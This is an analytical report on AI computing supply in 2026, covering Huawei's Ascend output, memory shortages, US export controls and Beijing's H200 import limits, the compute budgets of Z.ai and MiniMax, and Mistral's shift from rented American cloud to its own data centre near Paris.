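Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly as much as all the Chinese-made chips that ChinaTalk counted in April. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would provide under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's margins of error.

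Nobody outside Huawei knows its real production. For 2025, the US Commerce Department predicted 200,000 AI chips for the whole of China, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. The comparison with Nvidia changes little, however. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, tried a deliberately aggressive scenario with two million Ascends in 2026 and also got about 4%. (McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the US to keep its controls, so he had no reason to choose assumptions that flatter Huawei, but this scenario does.)

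Huawei's chips are also weak. In 8-bit arithmetic, its latest chip, the Ascend 950, has half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 950 is even slower than its predecessor, the 910C. This is because of how Huawei gets its chips made.

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's chips. Its best production lines are in the 5–7 nanometre class. These numbers name generations of manufacturing, and a lower number means that more transistors fit into the same area. SMIC fits about 113 million into a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese company TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. To catch up, SMIC would need advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore has to print a single layer in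 several passes on older machines, which is slower and leaves more defects. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips of this class worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

Defects are a bigger problem for large chips, since a single flaw can ruin the whole piece of silicon. The 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each. For the 950, Huawei shrank them to about 400, probably to get more working chips out of SMIC. Huawei could use the larger size earlier because TSMC had made many of the pieces. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent growth in Chinese chipmaking came from production in Taiwan.

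China struggles much more with manufacturing chips than with designing them. The BR100, which the Chinese company Biren announced in 2022, was allegedly the fastest AI chip on the market, slightly ahead of the H100. US restrictions stopped Biren from using TSMC, so it never made the chip in large numbers.

### The memory shortage

In 2026, memory limits Huawei even more than SMIC does. High-bandwidth memory comes in stacks that sit right beside the processor, and Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign ones before the US restricted sales in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate for the year's production looks like this:

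| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign stacks |

Only 16% of the chips have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the chips use slower memory, and Huawei designed these for processing users' prompts, which requires less memory bandwidth. They are probably less useful for training, so the figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents overstates how much the year's production adds to training capacity.

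Because of the stockpile, the December 2024 rule didn't fully limit production in 2025, and the shortage will mostly affect models that Chinese developers train from 2027 onwards.

Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, but if Huawei had to rely on them alone, it could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei by then, down from 73 times, but also expects it to get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

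This is good evidence that export controls restrict China's chip supply, because the controls on tools, memory and the use of TSMC each block something that Huawei would otherwise buy. Without the controls, SMIC might still have trailed TSMC, even with the best machines, but Huawei could have had its chips made in Taiwan, as Nvidia does. Supply is short of demand. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues.

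### One large Chinese site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It estimates, partly from satellite images, that three buildings there hold Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, have 170 megawatts of power for the computers, and cost $6.4 billion. The first building opened in June 2025 with the equivalent of 19,000 H100s. The second roughly doubled the site's capacity in May 2026, and the third doubled it again in August.

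That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest, by Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of power in September, and Horinger has 18% of that. An Ascend site therefore seems to need more than twice as much electricity for the same peak speed. China has plenty of electricity, so this is less of a handicap than the shortage of chips.

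Horinger is small only by American standards. If Huawei used all 81,000 H100-equivalents for one 90-day run at 30% utilisation, they would perform:

81,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.3 × (7.8 × 10^6) = 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

This would be over seven times the estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and about half the estimate for Grok 3. The real total would be lower, because Huawei reported 30% utilisation for a run on only about 6,000 chips, and Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress 40–75% of the time because of failures and restarts. Cunningham's range would still leave 0.75 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Huawei is unlikely to give a single run the whole site, half of which opened only in August. Even so, if Chinese training runs stay near 10^25 FLOP through 2027, it won't be because China lacks a big enough site.

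### Models trained on Chinese chips

Developers have rarely used Chinese chips for their main training runs. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained only on Chinese chips was Spark 3.5, which iFlytek released in January 2024. iFlytek was under US sanctions, so it had more reason than most developers to use Chinese chips. Huawei trained its own models, but the runs it disclosed used only several thousand chips.

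A much larger claim came from Meituan, a food-delivery company, in June 2026. It said it had trained LongCat-2.0 from start to finish on 50,000 Chinese chips. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, notes that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's latest flagship. Only about 48 billion are active on average, and Meituan used more than 35 trillion training tokens, so the usual formula gives:

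6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

LongCat-2.0 therefore took three times as much training compute as DeepSeek's V3, two-thirds as much as the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and about 3% as much as Grok 3.

No outsider has verified that Meituan trained its model using only Chinese chips. China Economic Review's *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Huawei and two smaller chipmakers, Moore Threads and MetaX, confirmed that their hardware supports the model. This means only that the finished model runs on their chips. None of the three confirmed supplying the 50,000 chips.

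Two clues suggest that most of the chips were Huawei's. A Chinese summary of Meituan's announcement, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), mentions work on faults in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. Meituan also disclosed that its chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham points out that this rules out the 910C and the 950 but fits the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes. He considers the account feasible and internally consistent, though Meituan didn't publish the length of the run, the utilisation or the failure rate.

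### What training on Ascend costs

Meituan did not report its chips' utilisation, but it can be roughly estimated from the company's other figures. Meituan says the cluster processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day. At 48 billion active parameters, that is about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for each of the 50,000 chips. A 910B has a peak of 3.76 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If Meituan used 910Bs and ran them all at once, utilisation was about 18%, roughly half of the 34% that DeepSeek got from its H800s when training V3. The 910B also has a lower peak speed than the H800, so each one would have done about a fifth as much training in the same time.

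The cluster of 50,000 chips therefore trained the model about as fast as 10,000 H800s would have, which is still five times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The run would have taken about five weeks at 1 trillion tokens a day.

Part of the loss comes from software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which Nvidia has been refining for almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is over ten years younger, and developers complain of crashes, bugs and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code over. It also sent engineers to help DeepSeek, which tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that they couldn't complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

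Larger clusters are harder to keep reliable, because one slow or faulty machine can hold up thousands of others. Meituan says it cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised utilisation by a factor of 1.5, but it gave no starting point for either, so these figures are little help in comparing the cluster with an Nvidia one. It also wrote its own versions of basic operations so that the same calculation always gave the same result, which makes hardware errors easier to catch. A company with Nvidia chips could have spent much of this effort on the model.

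Cunningham estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, so a developer needs its cluster for many months. The developer can't easily add chips from other Chinese makers, because those chips use different software and number formats. ByteDance and Tencent said they would use Huawei's chips to serve users and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

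LongCat-2.0 is strong evidence against the claim that Chinese companies can't train large models without Nvidia, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that they need more chips, time and engineering for the same training compute. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could repeat the pre-training of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on failures and utilisation. He estimates that the run took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 104 billion active parameters and as much training data as LongCat-2.0 used. But 50,000 chips is a sixth of the 950DTs that Huawei will make in 2026.

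### The H20 and the H200

Buying from Nvidia is still the quickest way to get more training compute into China. The H20 ban of April 2025 froze large orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. The US let sales resume that summer, but the Chinese government then refused to let the chips in.

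McGuire thought this was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, since Chinese companies were too short of compute to refuse any. In December 2025, Trump approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power.

BIS presumed that it would refuse any licence application until January 2026, when it set terms for granting licences case by case. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X both qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too fast. Nvidia may send China at most half as much H200 computing power as it has shipped to customers in the US, and it must certify that these exports won't delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the US must also test samples from every shipment. Because the chips come from Taiwan, this testing requires them to pass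 through the US, where they incur a 25% tariff.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved just over 879,000, about a quarter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, and that subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD. The records date from May and list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". Some of the unapproved applications may have been awaiting a decision, and buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need.

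### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

Beijing then limited imports of the H200 too. In early November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government wouldn't approve large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, officials had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for serving users.

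Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the previous quarter, or nearly 100,000 at $25,000 each. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Nvidia may have stopped because China wasn't admitting the chips already waiting, but pressure from Washington could also explain the decision.

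Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the stockpile is easy to compare with other quantities in this field:

| Compared with | Millions of H100-equivalents | 600,000 H200s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute Chinese companies can use (ChinaTalk, April 2026) | 2.8 | 21% |
| Chips inside China (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 | 33% |
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies (ChinaTalk) | 0.46 | 130% |
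| Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 0.88 | 68% |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 23 | 3% |

The figure of 600,000 may be too high. At least 300,000 of the approvals in the May records went to AMD, which leaves at most 579,000 for Nvidia. At last quarter's rate of sales, Nvidia would have needed more than six quarters to sell that many. Later licences and higher sales in the spring could explain the difference. Even half of the 600,000 would be a sixth of the total supply inside China.

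The stockpile matters more for training than its share of the total suggests. If it were split equally among the ten companies that the US had approved as buyers, each would get 60,000 H200s. At 40% utilisation, these could perform 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than half of Grok 3's training compute. The 10,000 that some companies received could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, slightly more than it took to train Doubao-pro, China's largest known run. Beijing has let its leading developers have enough H200s to match that run, but has kept them from getting enough to exceed it several times over.

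### How much of the shortage was Beijing's choice

The US had allowed the export of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, so Beijing is responsible for that part of the shortage. It isn't evidence that US export controls are holding China back, or that China lacks money. An H200 server with eight chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in October, three times the price a year earlier, even though the US had loosened its rules in the meantime. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no licence, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, enough to buy 1.4 million H200s.

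The US still accounts for more of the shortage than Beijing does. By May, BIS had left about 2.5 million of the requested chips unapproved, four times as many as Beijing was keeping in Hong Kong. Blackwell chips weren't on offer to China, and a server with eight of them cost more than 20 million yuan there. Beijing's refusals also can't explain the older gap, because Chinese training runs were already about eight times smaller in January 2025, before Beijing had turned away any H20s. The H20 is also a poor chip for training.

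McGuire's explanation for the H20 refusal, that Beijing was bargaining for a better chip, works less well for the H200, because Beijing had no obvious reason to refuse that chip once the US agreed to allow it. Beijing may now be holding out for Blackwells, but a simpler explanation is that it wants to guarantee a market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and accepts having less compute for a few years. The controls probably encouraged this policy, since Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before them, and the freeze on the H20 showed how quickly that supply could stop.

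If Beijing releases the stockpile, Chinese developers will gain up to a third more computing power at home within a few months. US rules will stay the same and the developers' finances will change little, so much larger training runs in the following year would mean that a lack of chips had been holding them back.

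## Z.ai and MiniMax: whether money is the limit

Looser export licences help only developers that can afford the chips. An H200 server costs about $900,000, which may be too much for many Chinese start-ups. Two start-ups, Z.ai (a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu) and MiniMax (from Shanghai), listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed what they spend on computing. Their accounts suggest that in 2024 and 2025 money limited them more than the export controls did. This is less clear for 2026, and it isn't true of China's largest technology companies.

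### What the two companies spent

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took each company's spending on computing for research from its listing documents. They then estimated how much of it went to the final training runs of released models, and set the results beside Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI:

| | MiniMax | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
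| Period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 2024 |
| Research compute | $141 million | $216 million | $5 billion |
| Share for final training runs | 22.6% | 12.3% | 9.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released. MiniMax's share is uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, though it seems to rent most of what it uses.

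Z.ai and MiniMax put at least as large a share of their budgets into final training runs as OpenAI did, so spending on other research doesn't explain why their runs are small. But OpenAI spent 35 times as much overall as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two Chinese companies combined.

### What the budgets would buy on an open market

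Suppose that there had been no export controls, and that both companies could have rented as many H100s as they liked at $2 an hour, roughly the market price in late 2024. MiniMax's budget would have paid for 70.5 million H100-hours, the same as renting about 8,000 chips for the whole year. At 40% utilisation, these would have performed:

(7.05 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

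Z.ai could have rented about 12,300 chips for a year, or 108 million H100-hours, enough for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. These are upper bounds, since they assume each company spent its entire research budget on one training run. Even so, MiniMax would have reached less than a third of the estimate for Grok 3, and Z.ai less than half. With the shares they actually gave to final runs, MiniMax would have had 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and Z.ai 1.9 × 10^25 for all the models they released in a year. ByteDance's Doubao-pro alone took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

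More favourable assumptions don't change the result much. At $1.50 an hour and 50% utilisation, Z.ai's whole budget buys 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, still less than the estimate for Grok 3's training. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but the comparison of budgets doesn't depend on it. The controls alone could explain why MiniMax bought so much less computing than OpenAI only if they had made each chip-hour 35 times as expensive. The largest mark-up on record is for H200 servers on China's unofficial market, which tripled in price within a year. Companies that rented abroad may have paid no premium, as Tencent's deal in Japan works out at about $1.80 an hour per H100-equivalent.

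The controls probably reduced the training compute these companies got for their money. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for them, partly because of the H800's slower links. Raising utilisation from 25% to 40% would give 60% more training compute for the same money, but this would close only a small part of the gap.

### Whether the controls kept the budgets small

A company that can't get chips also spends less on them, so a small compute budget could be a result of the controls. MiniMax had $1.05 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2025, over seven times its yearly spending on research compute. It had revenue of $79 million and an adjusted loss of $251 million in 2025, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so it had enough cash to cover about four more years of such losses. It may have been unable to find more chips, or it may have kept a reserve because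 it couldn't count on another round of funding.

MiniMax's spending after its listing helps to decide between these readings. Its research spending rose to $297 million in the first half of 2026, from $124 million a year earlier, mainly because it rented more cloud computing for training, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Pay for the entire staff grew by only $33 million, which leaves about $140 million of the increase, as much as MiniMax spent on research compute in the whole year to September 2025. If MiniMax had been unable to find chips, it couldn't have rented this much more computing, even with new money. Higher rental prices could explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it.

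Z.ai's spending grew more slowly after its listing. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts research costs at 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million), a third more than a year earlier, and refers to "persistent global supply constraints on compute". Use of Z.ai's models through its online platform grew more than fortyfold from the start of the year, even though the company roughly doubled its prices. A company with spare capacity would have less reason to raise prices, though Z.ai attributes its growth to better models. It has also moved much of the work of answering users to a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese chips.

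Z.ai says the shortage is global, and American companies also complain of one. Export controls make it worse for Chinese buyers, but some of them would have had to wait for chips anyway.

Some of Z.ai's models are small by choice. Z.ai designed GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, to be cheap to run. The model has 18 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on about 30 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as DeepSeek's V3, and would cost about $4.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour, under 2% of what Z.ai spent on research in half a year. For its stronger model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai kept the size of the previous version and spent a month on additional reinforcement learning, in which the model practises long tasks and learns from the results. The company thinks this currently brings the largest gains for its compute, but expects to need a larger base model next.

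Doubts about access to chips could also have discouraged investors, since a start-up that can't get chips has little use for more money. There was little sign of this by the summer of 2026. MiniMax raised HK$15.9 billion (about $2 billion) in July from new shares and convertible bonds, and Z.ai began a $5 billion sale of shares and convertible bonds, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). But raising money was becoming more expensive. MiniMax sold its shares at HK$268 each, whereas they had closed at HK$752.50 on 2 March, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026).

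With the July money, MiniMax had over $3.3 billion. At $2 an hour per H100, a run the size of Grok 3 would cost about $490 million. If final training remained 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute, all of that compute would cost $2.2 billion. MiniMax could just about afford that, though it may have to repay some $830 million of bonds in 2027. Chips have probably replaced money as the tighter limit on a run of that size. The run would need 114,000 H100s for 90 days, more than the 75,000 Nvidia chips that the US had approved for Alibaba, and renting that many abroad would now depend on the supplier getting a licence.

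### Capital expenditure in the two countries

China's large technology companies also spend far less than their American counterparts. The table gives both groups' capital expenditure, most of which now goes on data centres and the equipment inside them. The American figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Tencent's figure comes from *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (东方财富网, 2026), and Alibaba's from the Associated Press. ByteDance doesn't publish accounts, so its figure is a budget it was reportedly considering, according to *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026).

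| Company | July–September 2026 | Full year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Tencent | $12.2 billion | $25 billion by September |
| Alibaba | $7.6 billion | No figure |
| ByteDance | No figure | Up to $70 billion |

If ByteDance spent a quarter of the $70 billion in those three months, the Chinese companies together spent about $37 billion, compared with $210 billion for the four American ones. That gap of between five and six times is not much smaller than the eightfold gap in training compute that Epoch AI's trend lines gave for January 2025. The spending figures aren't fully comparable, because about a third of Amazon's spending was outside its cloud business, and capital expenditure can leave out much of what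 Chinese companies pay to rent chips abroad.

Capital expenditure depends partly on what suppliers can deliver, even in the US, so we can't conclude from Chinese companies' lower investment that they train smaller models for lack of money. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft had the money and faced no export controls at home. The cut was under 3% of the total, but supply limits should reduce spending much more in China, where companies can't legally buy Blackwell chips.

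Tencent spent more than six times as much as a year earlier, but its revenue grew by only 8%, so revenue growth can't explain the increase. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent has signed long-term supply contracts and made unusually large advance payments. Its president, Martin Lau, expects equipment prices to stay high through 2027 and fall sharply in 2028. Some of the extra money therefore went to higher prices caused by scarcity and to later deliveries, so Tencent didn't get six times as much computing power.

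Even so, Lau thinks the November rule will probably delay Tencent's next model, although he considers Chinese chips good enough for serving users. Tencent spends six times as much and still expects a delay in training, so it lacks suitable chips rather than money.

ByteDance is even less likely to be short of money. It made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. When it sought a $20 billion loan, banks offered more than $30 billion, and it decided to borrow $29.6 billion. The interest rate was 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark, compared with 0.85 on its previous foreign loan. Lenders evidently weren't holding back because of the controls, although they agreed to the loan before the November rule.

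Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a congressional committee in April that export controls and limited capital both hold back Chinese developers, start-ups above all. Chan is a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. To illustrate the shortage of capital he cited Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years, but at its latest quarterly rate Alibaba would spend that in 21 months. His account fits MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025 better than it fits the large companies in 2026. (DeepSeek falls in between, if Liang really did doubt that he could spend 20 billion yuan on chips.)

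ByteDance's budget is also large compared with what Chinese chipmakers can supply. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that the company was already giving them a larger share of its spending in May, partly because Beijing wanted it to. Huawei's site at Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At that price, $70 billion would pay for about 890,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole of 2026. ByteDance won't spend it all on Chinese chips, but Alibaba, Tencent and the start-ups want the same chips, so a bigger budget for any one of them would mostly leave fewer for the others.

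## Mistral: from rented American cloud to its own data centre

Mistral has had almost the opposite problem from ByteDance. The Paris start-up, founded in April 2023, could buy any chip Nvidia sold, but it began with little money and rented its chips from American companies. Mistral is therefore the best test of the claim that relying on American cloud providers keeps training runs small. It has since bought its own chips and installed them near Paris, so its models from before and after the move can be compared.

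### Where Mistral trained its models

Mistral signed its first contract with CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, in 2023. According to CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds With NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, the contract was for H100s, and clusters of H200s and Blackwells followed over the next two years. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, says in the same article that Mistral's models "were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure" and that doing without it "would've delayed us by at least a few months".

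The page is a customer story that CoreWeave uses as marketing, and it doesn't make clear which models Lacroix meant. In February 2024, Microsoft also agreed to support the training of Mistral's flagship models on its Azure cloud, but the announcement doesn't show that Mistral went on to train any particular model there. Both providers are American, so it matters little for the cloud explanation which of them Mistral used for a given model.

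In April 2025, Mistral was getting its first thousand Blackwell chips through CoreWeave, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA* (2025). But it trained Large 3, released that December, on 3,000 of the older H200s, according to Nvidia's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. Nvidia doesn't say where the training took place. CoreWeave is the most likely host, because it had set up H200 clusters for Mistral, while Mistral's own site was being fitted with Blackwells.

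That site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 40 kilometres south of Paris. According to Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*, the company decided in April 2025 to build up its own capacity, received the first chips in July, and began production use in February 2026. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026) reports that Mistral has been training models there since early 2026. Mistral owns the chips, but the facility belongs to Eclairion, a French data centre builder.

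Large 4, released as a preview in October 2026, is Mistral's first flagship model trained on the new hardware. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Blackwell chips "in our own data centres in Europe", according to its announcement (translated from French). The announcement doesn't name the site, but most of the training almost certainly took place at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral's second French site, at Les Ulis, is for inference, and its Swedish site is still under development.

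### Training compute of Large 3 and Large 4

Mistral hasn't published the number of training tokens for either model, so any estimate needs an assumption. If Large 3, with 41 billion active parameters, was trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, like other recent models of its kind, the usual formula gives:

6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (2 to 3 × 10^13) = 4.9 to 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, 3,000 H200s would need between seven and ten weeks for this, which is a normal length for a training run.

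Large 4 is harder to estimate, even though more is known about it. With the same range of tokens, counting operations gives about 6 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, whether the model has 49 billion active parameters, as Mistral said at the launch, or 52 billion. But Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the run lasted roughly two months, so the hardware formula is available too. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, and 60 days is 5.2 million seconds:

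3,800 × 2.5 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10^6) = 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

At 30–50% utilisation, the range is 1.5 to 2.4 × 10^25. The two methods differ by a factor of two or three, and there are several ways to reconcile them:

- Mistral may have used far more data. A total of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 66 trillion tokens. The training data covered more than 160 languages, and a large part of it was multilingual, so Mistral had more text to draw on than a developer working mainly in English.
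- Utilisation may have been low. If the model saw 20 to 30 trillion tokens, the chips ran at only 12–18% of their peak speed. Lacroix has described his team "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers" at the new site.
- The two months may include reinforcement learning. The chips then spend much of their time generating answers for the model to learn from, which usually means lower utilisation than pre-training.

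A fair range for Large 4 is therefore 0.6 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This excludes the three further weeks of reinforcement learning that Mistral did before releasing the weights in late October. Even the top of the range is about a fifteenth of the estimate for Grok 3.

Large 3 has 675 billion total parameters, nearly the same as DeepSeek's V3. Mistral could buy or rent unrestricted chips, but it used only about 1,000 more chips than DeepSeek had used a year earlier to train V3, which ran on slowed-down H800s. Training runs can therefore stay this small without export controls. The controls could still be what limits Chinese companies with much more money than Mistral.

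### 18,000 chips or 13,800

Sources give different numbers for the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The first public plan, in insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025), was for 18,000 chips and 40 megawatts. In June 2026, Nvidia wrote that 18,000 "GB200 systems" were already operating. But the $830 million loan Mistral took out in March 2026 paid for 13,800 newer GB300 chips, according to both Linklaters, the banks' law firm, and Gide, Mistral's law firm.

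The two figures probably count different things. When Nvidia described the plan in June 2025, the 18,000 included both Blackwell chips and the later Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300. Mistral's timeline lists GB200s arriving in July 2025 and GB300s in December. If 13,800 of the 18,000 are GB300s, the other 4,200 are GB200s from the first deliveries. On this reading, Nvidia's 2026 post gives the correct total but mislabels some of the chips.

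A third count comes from SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026), which treats each GB300 as a unit with two graphics chips, making 27,600 chips from the loan alone. The site probably had too little power for that many. SpaceX's Colossus 2 gets about 1,200 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, and at that rate the 44 megawatts Mistral had after the purchase would run about 21,500 Blackwell chips, enough for 18,000 but not 27,600.

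The best figure for the whole site is therefore 18,000 chips, or 45,000 H100-equivalents, although Mistral hasn't published a breakdown by chip type. OpenAI was using nearly 40 times as much computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### What the site could train

If Mistral used all 18,000 chips for one run of 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform:

18,000 × 2.5 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) = 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

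The 13,800 newer chips alone would perform 1.1 × 10^26. The table compares the larger figure with some actual runs.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | The site's 90-day total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9–7.4 × 10^24 | 19–28 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.6–2.4 × 10^25 | 6–24 |
| ByteDance's Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 0.4 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 0.3 |
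| Largest American runs of 2026 (outside estimates) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0.1 |

A Mistral run on this scale would use more compute than any Chinese run with a published estimate, but far less than xAI used in early 2025. If utilisation on the new hardware is 12–18%, the site's total falls to 4–6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Mistral used only about a fifth of the site's 18,000 chips for Large 4. Some of the GB300s may not have been ready when the run began, since the banks expected them to start operating between April and June 2026. Others were presumably being used for experiments, to answer users or by outside customers, the first of whom arrived in March. Gide adds that Mistral will make some of the capacity available to Nvidia. Mistral now has the hardware for a larger run than Large 4, and Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, told VentureBeat that larger models are to come.

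### Whether renting held Mistral back

In the foreword to a Mistral policy playbook, chief executive Arthur Mensch writes that Europeans are "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance" and that "controlling our AI and infrastructure is not optional". The dangers he lists include surveillance, economic decline and a weaker voice in the world. When Mistral launched its cloud service in June 2025, it argued that two or three powerful companies shouldn't own all AI infrastructure.

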